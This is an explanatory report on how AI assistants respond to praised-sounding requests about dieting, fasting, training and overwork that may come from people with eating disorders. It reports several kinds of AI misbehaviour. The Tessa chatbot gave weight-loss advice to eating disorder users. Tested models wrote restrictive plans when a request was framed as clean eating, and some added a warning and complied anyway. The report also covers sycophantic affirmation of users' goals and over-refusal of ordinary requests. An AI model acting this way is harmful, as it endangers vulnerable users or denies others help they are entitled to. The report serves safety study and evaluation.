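# Detecting harm hidden inside socially celebrated requests to AI assistants

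## When dieting, fasting, training and work become dangerous

Many people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for help with eating less, fasting, exercising harder or getting through more work. These are socially endorsed requests, meaning they seek help with behaviour that mainstream culture praises. Most are harmless, but a few come from people who are ill or whose habits are already injuring them, and these can be worded the same way as the harmless ones.

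Suppose one person writes to an assistant, "I want to get serious about my diet. Plan a week of simple meals and help me stick to it." Another sends the same request but ends it with "keep me disciplined." The first could be someone like Vanessa Crain, a 47-year-old teacher interviewed for Oman Observer's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story. After a diagnosis of heart disease, Crain had Claude plan her meals around a diet that her cardiologist recommended, and within a week she had more energy. The second sender already eats too little and is afraid of gaining weight. She wants a plan because firm rules make it easier to go without food. The assistant can't tell from the messages which sender is which, and a plan that is good for the first may make the second more ill.

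More than 500 readers told the newspaper about using chatbots for nutrition, and their stories were overwhelmingly positive. But a dietitian in the same article described a patient who had many conversations with ChatGPT about bloating and stomach pain and ended up eating only a handful of foods for months. The patient lost a worrying amount of weight and suffered fatigue and hair loss.

### Eating disorders and disordered eating

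An eating disorder is a diagnosable mental illness of eating behaviour. Three are especially relevant here:

- **Anorexia nervosa:** a person restricts food to the point of a significantly low body weight. The person typically fears gaining weight, and may not see how serious the low weight is.
- **Bulimia nervosa:** a person has repeated binges, which means eating an unusually large amount with a sense of having lost control, and then tries to make up for them. Fasting and heavy exercise are two of the ways people do this.
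- **Binge eating disorder:** a person has repeated binges and marked distress about them, without regular attempts to make up for them.

These illnesses bring physical complications and a higher risk of death, as Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) note when introducing their tests of AI models in *Safer for Whom?* They typically begin in adolescence or young adulthood, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026).

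Disordered eating is a wider term for harmful eating behaviour, whether or not it meets the criteria for a diagnosis. The dietitian's patient, for example, was plainly harmed, though the article does not mention a diagnosis. The wider term matters because Wang and colleagues place much of the risk outside diagnosed illness. Rigid dieting, fear of weight gain and self-worth that depends on appearance may come before an eating disorder or make one worse.

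Dieting is common and usually does not become dangerous, so dieting alone is weak evidence of harm. Three things separate a harmful diet from an ordinary one. The first is loss of control. The person can no longer bend the rules, and an unplanned meal with friends causes panic or guilt rather than the mild annoyance an ordinary dieter might feel. The second is physical damage, such as faintness or loss of strength. The third is that the person continues despite the damage, whereas an ordinary dieter who starts to feel faint will usually eat something, and will drop a plan that makes them ill.

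Nagata and colleagues use similar signs to describe unhealthy dependence on AI tools: loss of control, impaired functioning, distress and continued use despite bad consequences. They do not apply these signs to diets, but the same signs fit dieting fairly well.

Fasting needs a little more care, because going without food is the point of it. An ordinary fast has an end and allows exceptions. Islamic law, for instance, exempts people who are ill from the Ramadan fast. Fasting starts to look like disordered eating when the person keeps extending it, refuses exemptions that their own tradition offers, or feels unable to eat normally afterwards. A long fast can also harm someone who has no psychological problem, for example if they take certain diabetes medicines.

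### Compulsive exercise and overwork

Compulsive exercise is exercise that a person feels driven to do and continues despite injury, illness or other harm. The main diagnostic manuals do not list it as a separate illness. It often accompanies an eating disorder but can occur without one.

Whether a person can rest when they need to is a better guide to danger than how many hours they train. A professional cyclist may train for most of the day and be healthy, while someone who runs for forty minutes each morning may be in trouble if they run on a stress fracture because they can't bear to miss a day. Training that isn't compulsive can also harm the body if the person eats too little to cover the energy it uses. Sports physicians call the resulting damage relative energy deficiency in sport. It can affect hormones, bones and the heart, and an athlete can develop it just by not realising how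 much food they need.

Overwork is the loosest of these terms and is not a diagnosis. It means working so long or so intensely that the work damages a person's health or ability to function. The nearest official term is burnout, which the World Health Organization classifies as an occupational phenomenon rather than a medical condition.

The test of lost control also works differently for overwork. Some people feel driven to work and are anxious or guilty when they stop. Others would gladly stop but have rent to pay or a manager who expects an answer at midnight. Both can become ill from lack of sleep, so physical damage and persistence despite harm are more dependable signs of overwork than a feeling of compulsion. Advice about letting go of perfectionism might help someone who feels driven to work but would be close to useless to someone under outside pressure.

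### Why the person, friends and doctors may not see it

Psychologists call a behaviour ego-syntonic when a person feels it is part of who they are or want to be, and so doesn't see it as a symptom. The opposite is ego-dystonic. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, usually experience their intrusive thoughts as alien and unwanted.

Restricting food is often ego-syntonic, meaning that it feels consistent with the person's own values and self-image. Wang and colleagues note that people with eating disorders may have limited insight into their condition and may see disordered behaviour as a step towards a personal goal. Such a person can ask an assistant for help with weight loss or exercise without any sense that the request is harmful. Binge eating, by contrast, distresses most people who do it, but they may ask for a stricter diet as the cure. The standard cognitive-behavioural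 account of bulimia holds that strict dieting helps to bring on the next binge.

This makes it risky for an assistant to wait for a disclosure, which is a user's explicit statement of a diagnosis or vulnerability. People who do not think they are ill have nothing to disclose, and others know they are ill but would rather not say so. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 18% use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Among people who use chatbots for health, however, 26% are not too comfortable or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with one. Some people who turn to an assistant for privacy may therefore still withhold facts that would change its answer.

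Praise from other people adds to the delay. Someone complimented on visible weight loss takes it as evidence that the plan is working, and easing off would mean giving up the approval along with the habit. Friends tend to see results such as a finished marathon, a promotion or smaller clothes. They are less likely to see the skipped meals or the painkillers before a run, and voicing concern about an achievement can feel like envy. At work, an employer who benefits from the long hours may reward them with money.

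Clinicians live in the same culture, so a doctor may congratulate a patient with a high body weight on losing a lot of it and never ask how it happened. Stereotypes make doctors even less likely to ask. Wang and colleagues and Nagata and colleagues both describe a common belief that eating disorders mainly affect young or thin White women, and a man or a heavier patient who restricts food does not match that stereotype.

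This account of praise rests on clinical reasoning, not on measurements of how long praise delays someone from noticing the problem. It is probably strongest for eating disorders, where limited insight is a recognised part of the illness. It is more speculative for work, since many overworked people know they are exhausted.

### How many people ask assistants about diet, fitness and health

About half of US adults (49%) use AI chatbots, and 40% of those users get diet and fitness information from them, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). That is 20% of all US adults, or more than 50 million people. The same share gets medical advice from chatbots.

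Other surveys found similar figures, although their questions differed. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, with speed the most common. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 25% of the more than 5,500 adults surveyed in late 2025 had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise, level with physical symptoms as the most common topic, and 14% said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider.

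Companies' own records show in more detail what people ask for. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations that users around the world had with Microsoft's assistant in January 2026. An AI model sorted short summaries of the conversations into categories. Fitness, lifestyle and coaching made up 9.0% of the conversations. Within that category, the largest topic was tailored meal plans, calorie targets and nutrition advice for specific goals (26.6%), followed by strength training (13.4%). About one health conversation in 42 (26.6% of 9.0%) was therefore a request for a personal eating plan or something close to it. The real share is likely to be higher, because general questions about healthy eating and supplements were counted in a separate, much larger category of health information.

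One in 42 is a small fraction of a very large number. OpenAI has said that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) puts healthcare at more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. If even a tenth of those people asked about food or exercise, ChatGPT would be advising some 23 million people a week.

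Requests that involve dangerous overwork are harder to count. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed US adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but nobody can tell from a request to draft a memo whether the writer has slept. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, found that 26% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance concerned their profession or career, nearly as many as the 27% about health and wellness. Neither work figure shows how many people were planning to go without rest.

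### What shapes an assistant's answer

Developers can influence an answer at several points. The first is training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and developers then adjust it, partly by having people rate its answers. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025), a strongly worded commentary, points out that the text includes promotional material from the diet industry. The ratings can favour answers that please the user, which Nagata and colleagues connect to sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree too readily. The next is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation. A fitness company that builds its app on someone else's model can use the system prompt to make the assistant a demanding coach or a cautious one. Many services also run classifiers, separate models that label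 messages or conversations by risk and can trigger a block or a more careful reply. Developers can also add features to the product around the model, such as age settings and banners with helpline numbers. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a banner that draws on a network of helplines and services in more than 170 countries, though it is discussed in connection with suicide and self-harm, not eating.

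### How this differs from openly harmful requests

Some requests justify caution by their topic alone, such as those for writing that glorifies starvation or for help deceiving a doctor about an eating disorder. A classifier can learn to recognise these topics, and refusing does little harm because few people have a harmless reason to ask.

A request for a meal plan contains no such warning. Refusing all meal plan requests would fail the tens of millions of people who ask for ordinary reasons, including patients like Crain who are following a doctor's advice. Wang and colleagues add that blanket refusal may treat normal concerns about food and appearance as signs of illness. In this area, judging requests by topic would usually lead to over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests.

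The harm depends on who receives the advice. In 2023, users found that Tessa, a chatbot offered by the US National Eating Disorders Association, was recommending diets, vigorous exercise and frequent weighing, and the association had to withdraw it, as Psychiatric Times recounts. Much of that advice would be unremarkable in a magazine article about losing weight, but Tessa was giving it to people who had come for help with eating disorders.

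Tessa's operators at least knew who their users were likely to be. A general assistant usually has to rely on implicit cues, which are signs of vulnerability in what users say or ask when they haven't disclosed a problem. These cues can be slight. Wang and colleagues took questions from an online eating disorder forum and paraphrased a typical one, which asks how to lose weight within a month. Apart from the fast pace, the only sign of illness is an abbreviation for a final target weight, which is familiar in pro-anorexia communities but meaningless to most other people.

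## How social approval gets a risky request past safeguards

If the writer of that forum question had left out the abbreviation and said they wanted to eat clean and be more disciplined, the clearest sign of illness would have disappeared, and the request would have sounded like one a doctor might applaud. This is normative framing, wording that presents a request as a matter of health, discipline, faith or ambition. The writer may not intend to deceive anyone, since restricting food is often ego-syntonic, meaning it fits the person's own values and self-image.

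Presenting a risky request as socially approved can affect an assistant's answer in several ways. The model has learned from text that treats weight loss and discipline as good. Its safety training concentrates on named topics and diagnoses, which the request doesn't mention. It tends to agree with the user's goal, and the user may add that a doctor approves. Researchers have tested these steps separately, so it is an inference that they work together. The evidence is strongest that safeguards depend on a disorder being named, and weakest for the effect of claiming professional approval. Almost all of it concerns food. The same account may apply to hard training and long hours, which people also praise as discipline, but that is a guess by analogy.

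### Training text that praises thinness

A language model learns by predicting text, and so picks up which words and judgements tend to go together. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020) showed this in *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning* with word2vec, a much simpler model than today's chatbots. Word2vec turns each word into a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. They trained it on New York Times articles and measured how words about body weight related to gender, morality, health and social class. The model linked obesity to immorality, poor health and low class.

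A model that learns from public health text and mainstream news, such as the New York Times, can pick up the idea that losing weight is good without ever seeing material that a safety team would remove, such as posts from a pro-anorexia forum. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster trace the moral view of weight back more than a century. Slimness became a visible mark of self-restraint in the United States between 1890 and 1910, doctors increasingly took on weight control from the 1950s, and by 2001 the government was treating weight control as something close to a civic duty. Researchers often call this set of beliefs diet culture, which *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) defines as a system that equates thinness with health and oppresses people who don't fit its standards.

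In a later experiment, described in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting, body image and eating disorders, and grouped the users by who retweeted whom. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of Meta's Llama-3 model on the posts of each of six communities. Each copy answered questions from a standard screening questionnaire for eating disorders.

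The copy trained on pro-eating-disorder posts scored 45.0 on concern about weight and shape, where a higher score means more risk. The copy trained on posts about keto and other diets had the next highest score, 33.3. Both copies also met all three of the other high-risk criteria. The copy trained on posts about healthy lifestyles and weight loss met only one of those three criteria and scored only 13.3, the same score as the copy trained on posts from critics of diet culture.

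Diet talk can thus teach a model attitudes close to those of openly pro-eating-disorder posts, but talk about losing weight doesn't always have this effect. The diet community in this study may have been closer to illness than most dieters are, because the researchers started their search from terms that promote eating disorders. Each copy of the model had learned heavily from a single community, whereas an assistant learns from all of them and then goes through safety training, so we can only infer how much of this attitude remains in a finished assistant.

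### Tessa: ordinary advice for the wrong people

Tessa, the chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew in 2023, was originally a scripted program for women at risk of an eating disorder, and its automatic praise caused problems even then. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a review of up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. One user, asked when they had felt best about their body, replied that it was when they were underweight. The scripted answer praised the user for recognising a moment of confidence and offered to help them feel that way more often. The researchers later replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral statements.

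In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the head of Cass said the association's contract covered this change, but the association's chief executive said nobody had told her organisation about it.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot Tessa in late May 2023 and asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Its suggestions included resources on healthy eating habits. When she asked for more detail, it recommended a weekly rate of weight loss, a daily calorie limit and a calorie deficit. Gizmodo reported that the advice was to lose weight "safely and sustainably." Maxwell told Michigan Public that the recommendations "might sound benign to the general listener" but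 that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder. BBC News reported in June 2023 that screenshots posted by other users showed Tessa still recommending calorie restriction after being told that the user had an eating disorder.

The association took Tessa down within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots. Its chief executive told VentureBeat that among 5,289 people who had used the chatbot "we hadn't seen anything like that." TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reported that she also blamed "bad actors" for tricking it. But Michigan Public found that in October 2022 the head of another eating disorder charity had already sent in screenshots of Tessa urging her to choose healthy snacks over unhealthy ones. Cass said this wording came from the scripted part of Tessa, but a leader of the original research team denied having written it. Whoever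 wrote it, the wording was ordinary enough to reach users of an eating disorder service.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) points out that nobody can assume a chatbot will perform as it did in a trial once its software changes. The Tessa case is also relevant to social approval. Maxwell disguised nothing and mentioned eating disorders in her first question, yet the chatbot still gave her mainstream weight-loss advice. The accounts establish what Tessa wrote, but not whether any user became more ill as a result.

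### Safeguards that respond to named dangers

Developers teach models to refuse mainly by training them on known kinds of misuse. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes the usual targets of this training as explicitly harmful tasks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's rules), but a request for a diet plan is neither.

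Experiments on child safety suggest that models can respond more to alarming words than to the underlying need for care. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) tested six models and found that good performance in familiar harm contexts did not reliably carry over to requests that seemed benign, such as those for entertainment recommendations. Adding a single word such as "vulgar" made most of the models behave more safely, although the need to protect a child was already present. The added word may also have changed the request's meaning, so this evidence is not conclusive.

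Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, ran a more direct test on eating. They built 11,712 prompts by combining a request with a context, meaning background from the user. In neutral contexts, the user stated an everyday goal such as eating well, eating clean or losing weight. In risky contexts, the user disclosed an eating disorder or made a misleading claim, such as being a doctor who treats eating disorders.

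The requests also came in two kinds. Ordinary ones asked for a meal plan or a recommendation, or whether the user could eat a certain food. Risky ones asked for a plan with a very low calorie limit, or whether the user could eat something that isn't food, such as chalk. (Eating non-food items sometimes accompanies severe restriction.)

The researchers sent every prompt to three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each has between 7 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A rule-based program sorted the answers into full refusals, partial refusals and direct answers, and it agreed with human labels on 267 of 268 answers. The table shows how often each model fully refused.

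| Context | Request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy eating or weight loss | Ordinary | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Healthy eating or weight loss | Risky | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Disorder or misleading claim | Ordinary | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Disorder or misleading claim | Risky | 70% | 83% | 97% |

Gemma showed the sharpest contrast. It refused 94% of ordinary requests when the context disclosed a disorder or made a misleading claim, but only 2% of risky requests when the context was healthy eating or weight loss. So it would probably refuse to answer a person who said they had anorexia and asked whether they could eat butter, but would probably give a severely restrictive plan to a person who said they wanted it for clean eating.

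The 2% figure needs some care, however, because only 24 of the 264 prompts behind it asked for the low-calorie plan. The other 240 asked about eating non-food items, and the program counted any direct answer as a failure to refuse, even "no, don't eat chalk."

The contrast still holds in a fairer comparison. Gemma fully refused only five requests in that whole condition, so it refused at most five of the 24 requests for a low-calorie plan, or 21%. When the same request came with a disclosed disorder or a misleading claim, the study's totals imply that Gemma refused at least about 90% of the time. The request was equally restrictive in both cases, and the main difference was that the second context named an illness.

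The exact name of the disorder also affected how often Llama refused. With the same requests paired with each term, it refused 82% of prompts that mentioned anorexia nervosa, 73% of those that mentioned anorexia and 41% of those that mentioned binge eating disorder. It refused 5% of prompts that named no disorder. People normally use "anorexia" and "anorexia nervosa" for the same illness, so the nine-percentage-point gap between them is hard to justify by a difference in risk.

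Pucci and colleagues suggest that better-known disorders get more protection because they appear more often in training data. They did not test this, and it fits awkwardly with the fact that the more clinical term got more refusals than the everyday one. (Refusals also varied with the user's stated gender, which belongs with the evidence on which users are missed.)

These results show how a safeguard can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often current products fail. All three models date from 2024 and are far smaller than those behind the leading assistants. The researchers ran them without a system prompt or a separate classifier, and tested only single messages. They also cut off each answer at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which would have removed any warning at the end of a long meal plan.

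### What the clinician counted as unsafe

Refusal rates don't show whether the answers were harmful, so a co-author who is a clinician specialising in eating disorders rated 268 of them. When a risky request was combined with a healthy-eating or weight-loss context, the clinician rated 15 of each model's 21 answers (71%) unsafe. Pucci and colleagues do not separate the low-calorie plans from the non-food questions in these ratings.

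Across all conditions, the clinician rated 57% of answers safe, including every full refusal. Among answers that gave advice, the safe share was only 44.7%. Some unsafe answers recommended seeing a specialist and then gave the diet advice anyway, which Pucci and colleagues call "disclaimer-compliance." A test that only looked for a warning would pass these answers.

The ratings of harmless-looking exchanges are harder to interpret. When both the context and the request were neutral, the clinician rated 32% of Gemma's advice and 30% of Llama's unsafe, compared with 4% of Qwen's. In comments on such answers, the clinician criticised them for sorting foods into healthy and less healthy, talking about moderation and portion control, and constantly suggesting stereotypically "clean" foods such as grilled chicken and quinoa. Under the study's definition, advice is unsafe if it could plausibly sustain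 restrictive or compulsive eating, or a preoccupation with optimising one's diet, even if it includes warnings.

That standard would have been sensible for Tessa, but applying it to everyone would rule out much ordinary nutrition advice. An assistant could hardly help Vanessa Crain, the teacher with heart disease, without mentioning that some foods were better for her than others.

The study's measure of "food noise" has the same problem. Clinicians use this term for persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. Pucci and colleagues extend it to language that might encourage such thoughts, which they detect by searching answers for words on several lists. The lists cover calories and quantities, restriction, diet-culture descriptions, cooking methods, mealtimes, ways of feeling full and common "healthy" foods. The entries include "limit sodium" and "limit saturated fats", which are standard advice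 for people with heart disease. They also include "fresh" and "broccoli", so an answer to a question about broccoli counts as a match just for naming the vegetable.

Between 74% and 86% of answers to neutral prompts contained a restriction-related term, and between 79% and 87% contained a diet-culture term. These figures probably reflect the breadth of the word lists more than danger to users.

A food-noise result is more informative. Among Llama's answers that were not full refusals, matching words made up 9.4% of the text when context and request were both neutral and 9.8% when both were risky. Llama rarely answered in the risky case, but when it did, its language was no more careful. This would be expected if its safeguard mostly affects whether it answers and has little effect on how. Gemma's share fell from 9.1% to 1.3%, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. The mix of questions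 the models answered also changed between the conditions.

Pucci and colleagues had no second clinical rater for safety, and another clinician might have rated it differently. When Chu and colleagues asked two people with expertise in eating disorders whether individual tweets were harmful, the annotators' agreement score was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

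Few dietitians would give a stranger a very restrictive plan without asking questions, so objecting to such plans does not require a fine judgement. The ratings of everyday advice, however, depend on who is likely to read it. For a general assistant, it seems more reasonable to treat those ratings as a warning about how some vulnerable readers may interpret ordinary language than as a count of unsafe answers.

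### Agreeing with the user's goal

Sycophancy adds to the problem because normative framing gives a model a goal that is easy to endorse. Much of the research on sycophancy concerns factual errors. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), for instance, defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, such as that 18 minus 12 is 5. It treats praise as a separate behaviour and mentions "framing acceptance" as another form of sycophancy.

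Framing acceptance is the most relevant kind here. A model that helps someone stick to a stricter diet accepts the assumption that eating less is good for that person. The request contains no false statement that the model could correct.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) is closer to this situation because it examines how models respond to people's actions. The 11 models tested affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the user's account mentioned manipulation or deception. People also trusted sycophantic models more. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found some sycophancy in all seven categories of prompt tested, with the most severe in the two built around personal validation. A message such as "tell me I'm doing well on this diet" would fall naturally into that group.

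Training is a likely cause. *Position* (2026) argues that when human ratings reward affirmation, models learn to confuse supporting a person with endorsing what the person believes or plans. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it describes the danger for a dieter well. "I can see how much effort this takes" supports the dieter, while "Your discipline is paying off" endorses the diet and, if the dieter is afraid of eating, praises a symptom. Tessa's early script contained the same mistake, but its designers had written the compliment in advance, so it did not come from learned sycophancy.

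None of these studies measured sycophancy in conversations about disordered eating, so its role there is inferred. Pucci and colleagues' results can't confirm it, because a model that writes a very restrictive plan may be endorsing the user's goal or just following an instruction. Separating the two would require sending the same request with and without a stated goal such as clean eating.

An experiment on drug information gives some reason to think developers can reduce this kind of compliance. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models illogical requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate. The models complied up to 100% of the time, even though they had the knowledge to spot the mistake. Telling the models they could decline and prompting them to recall the relevant facts made them reject far more of these requests, as did fine-tuning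 on examples, and rejection rates became nearly perfect.

That fix worked because the requests contained an error that the models could recognise. A diet request may contain no error. The missing fact is the user's state of health, which a model can't recall if the user never provided it.

### Claims of professional approval

Users can also make a request look legitimate by mentioning a doctor or dietitian. The clinicians Pucci and colleagues consulted said that some people with ego-syntonic eating disorders avoid ordinary care, look to AI for support that won't challenge them, and may falsely claim that a doctor has approved what they are doing. Developers also describe such framings in their own reports, which are covered later with the evidence on current models. But many people who mention a doctor are telling the truth, as Crain would have been, and an assistant usually has no way to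 check.

Pucci and colleagues conclude that claims of professional authority made Qwen substantially more compliant. Qwen answered 94% of prompts that invoked a doctor and 48% of prompts that made no such claim.

However, the two groups contained different requests. The prompts that invoked a doctor asked only for meal plans or food recommendations, which Qwen nearly always provided. The other group consisted mostly of questions about whether the user could eat a particular item, which Qwen refused much more often. Among meal-plan and recommendation requests alone, Qwen answered 94% of those that invoked a doctor and about 98% of those that did not. Gemma refused about 97% of these requests in risky contexts whether or not they invoked a doctor, and Llama's compliance rose slightly at most. The difference in requests also at least partly explains why Pucci and colleagues found longer and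 more detailed diet content for the doctor prompts, since meal plans contain more foods and quantities than answers to yes-or-no questions.

This experiment therefore gives no good evidence that a claim of approval weakened the safeguards, but it doesn't show that such claims are harmless either. Every prompt that mentioned a professional also named an eating disorder, which was often enough on its own to make Gemma and Llama refuse. The study did not test the more worrying case, in which a user names no disorder and says only that a doctor recommended losing weight.

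## Warning signs in requests about eating and fasting

When a user doesn't mention an eating disorder and says only that they want to lose weight, an assistant can learn more from how they describe the diet than from the goal, especially how extreme they want it to be and what happens when they break it.

The table pairs ordinary requests with more worrying ones that share the same goal. The wording is illustrative.

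| Sign | Ordinary version | More worrying version |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and speed | "I'd like to lose some weight before my wedding next summer." | "The wedding is soon. What's the least I can eat until then?" |
| Rigid rules | "Give me a meal plan I can mostly stick to." | "Give me a plan with no exceptions. One slip ruins the whole day." |
| Guilt and compensation | "I overdid it at a party. How do I get back on track?" | "I had cake at a party. How far do I have to run to cancel it out?" |
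| Secrecy | "How do I get my family on board with healthier dinners?" | "My family can't find out I'm doing this." |
| Fear of eating with others | "What's a healthy choice at an Italian restaurant?" | "I can't let my friends see me eat. How do I get out of dinner?" |
| Goals that move | "I've reached my goal. How do I stay here?" | "I've reached my goal again and still feel huge. Help me set a lower one." |
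| Physical symptoms | "I felt faint at the gym. Should I be eating more?" | "I keep feeling faint. How do I stay on the diet anyway?" |

### How much each sign is worth

A request for quick results is easy to spot, but it is also easy to read too much into, since many people want quick results before a wedding and come to no harm. Asking for the least one can eat is more worrying, because going without food has become the aim.

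Rigid rules matter partly because the person may turn an assistant's answer into another rule. In *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 eating disorder specialists about generative AI. One said that people with anorexia may treat information about a "normal" diet as a set of rules. Another said that black-and-white thinking makes it hard for patients to question advice that sounds authoritative. Most users would take a typical portion size as a rough guide, but such a person could come to treat it as a limit they are afraid to exceed.

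Wang and colleagues name guilt after eating, fear of weight gain and anxiety about eating with others as emotions that can reveal a user's vulnerability even when the user doesn't disclose it. Guilt alone is weak evidence, since many people joke about having been "bad" after dessert. It is stronger evidence when the person feels they have to cancel out the food by exercising or skipping meals, which clinicians call compensation. Avoiding meals with others is also ambiguous. People turn down restaurant invitations over cost, allergies or shyness, so the reason they give is more informative than the refusal.

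Some privacy about a diet is normal, but a request for help hiding it from a parent or doctor is a warning sign, because treatment often starts with their concern. Winecoff and Klyman's experts explained that patients hide symptoms out of shame and to keep the disorder going without interference. Users can also hide why they are asking. One expert imagined a teenager asking which behaviours a parent should look out for and then avoiding those behaviours, and the teenager's question would look exactly like one from a worried parent.

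Patients with eating disorders often lower their goal weight as they lose weight. Ordinary dieters sometimes set a second goal, so a lowered goal is a stronger warning sign when reaching the first brought no relief. An assistant can notice the change only if the user mentions the earlier goal or the assistant still has a record of it.

Physical symptoms need attention whatever their cause. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF, 2022) lists rapid weight loss, a slow heart rate, delayed puberty and infrequent or missing periods among the signs of an eating disorder. Someone who keeps fainting on a diet needs medical care even if they have no eating disorder, so an assistant doesn't have to settle the diagnosis before taking the fainting seriously.

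Jargon from pro-anorexia communities is a strong clue, but its absence means little, and the vocabulary changes. Winecoff and Klyman write that after Instagram restricted searches for certain hashtags that promoted eating disorders, users altered the spellings, and those who adopted the new versions were more active and more supportive of the content. A fixed list of words would soon be out of date. It would also flag people in recovery, who may use the same terms to describe what they are leaving behind.

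### What specialists think safeguards overlook

Winecoff and Klyman's experts were clinicians, researchers and advocates, whom they found through their own contacts and then through referrals. The group included Sharon Maxwell, who exposed Tessa's dieting advice, and Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a co-author of both the earlier study of Tessa and Wang and colleagues' tests. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Winecoff and Klyman sorted the concerns into seven categories of AI-related harm, then asked the experts to check their interpretation:

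- giving general advice on diet and health, such as meal plans, calorie estimates and "healthy" weight ranges
- encouraging disordered behaviour, such as purging or suppressing hunger during a fast
- helping someone conceal symptoms
- creating "thinspiration", meaning images or text that inspire or pressure people to pursue an idealised body
- reinforcing negative beliefs about oneself, including through comparisons with other people
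- promoting excessive focus on the body, for example through workouts aimed at one body part
- repeating narrow views of who gets eating disorders

AI risk assessments have focused on content that openly promotes disordered eating or self-harm. The first AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, had a category for eating disorders but explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image. The category would therefore not have covered most socially endorsed requests about food.

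The experts mainly complained that assistants answer the literal question. A clinician who hears a question about calories can also draw on the patient's tone, history and body language. Savannah Erwin explained that if a patient asks why they need so many calories, a clinician may respond to the patient's uncertainty about feeding themselves rather than argue about the number. The right answer also depends on the person. Brittany Matheson, another expert, pointed out that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia.

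Other cues can appear in a conversation about any topic, whether exams or food. A user may tie their worth to their achievements, hold themselves to perfectionist standards or keep returning to the same self-criticism. A filter for dangerous subjects will miss these cues. Winecoff and Klyman also warn that a person may gradually move from general nutrition questions to more extreme ones, within one conversation or over several.

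General advice is the hardest category to apply. It covers most of what Vanessa Crain, the teacher with heart disease, wanted from Claude, and the experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm.

The interviews can show what problems experienced people worry about, but not how often those problems occur. Winecoff and Klyman did not systematically test any AI systems, and they chose people for their expertise rather than their own history of illness, although Maxwell has both. Wang and colleagues later graded models using the same seven categories, so their tests don't independently confirm that the categories are the right ones.

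### What screening questionnaires can and cannot offer

Doctors and researchers already have short questionnaires for detecting eating disorders. The best known brief one is the SCOFF, whose name comes from key words in its five yes-or-no questions. As *Prevalence and correlates of disordered eating at a large state university* sets them out, they cover whether the person:

- makes themselves sick because they feel uncomfortably full
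- worries that they have lost control over how much they eat
- has recently lost more than one stone (14 pounds) in three months
- believes they are fat when others say they are thin
- would say that food dominates their life

Two or more yes answers on the SCOFF questionnaire count as a positive result. *The use and misuse of the SCOFF screening measure over two decades* (Coop, Clark and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the questionnaire is meant to raise suspicion of an eating disorder, not to diagnose one.

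Researchers judge such a test by its sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the illness it doesn't flag. In the original study of the SCOFF, these were 100% and 87.5%. Later estimates were lower. Feltner, Peat and colleagues (2022), in *Eating Disorders in Adolescents and Adults*, combined ten studies of adults and found a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 80%. Requiring three yes answers lowered sensitivity to 69% and raised specificity to 90%. The only study of adolescents they found gave 73% and 78% at the usual threshold. An earlier meta-analysis of 25 studies had found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 83%.

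These numbers are respectable for five questions, but eating disorders are uncommon enough that most people in the general population who screen positive will not have one. The SCOFF was also designed with anorexia and bulimia in mind. *Further development of the 12-item EDE-QS* (Prnjak, Mitchison and colleagues, 2020) notes that it does not assess the symptoms of binge eating disorder.

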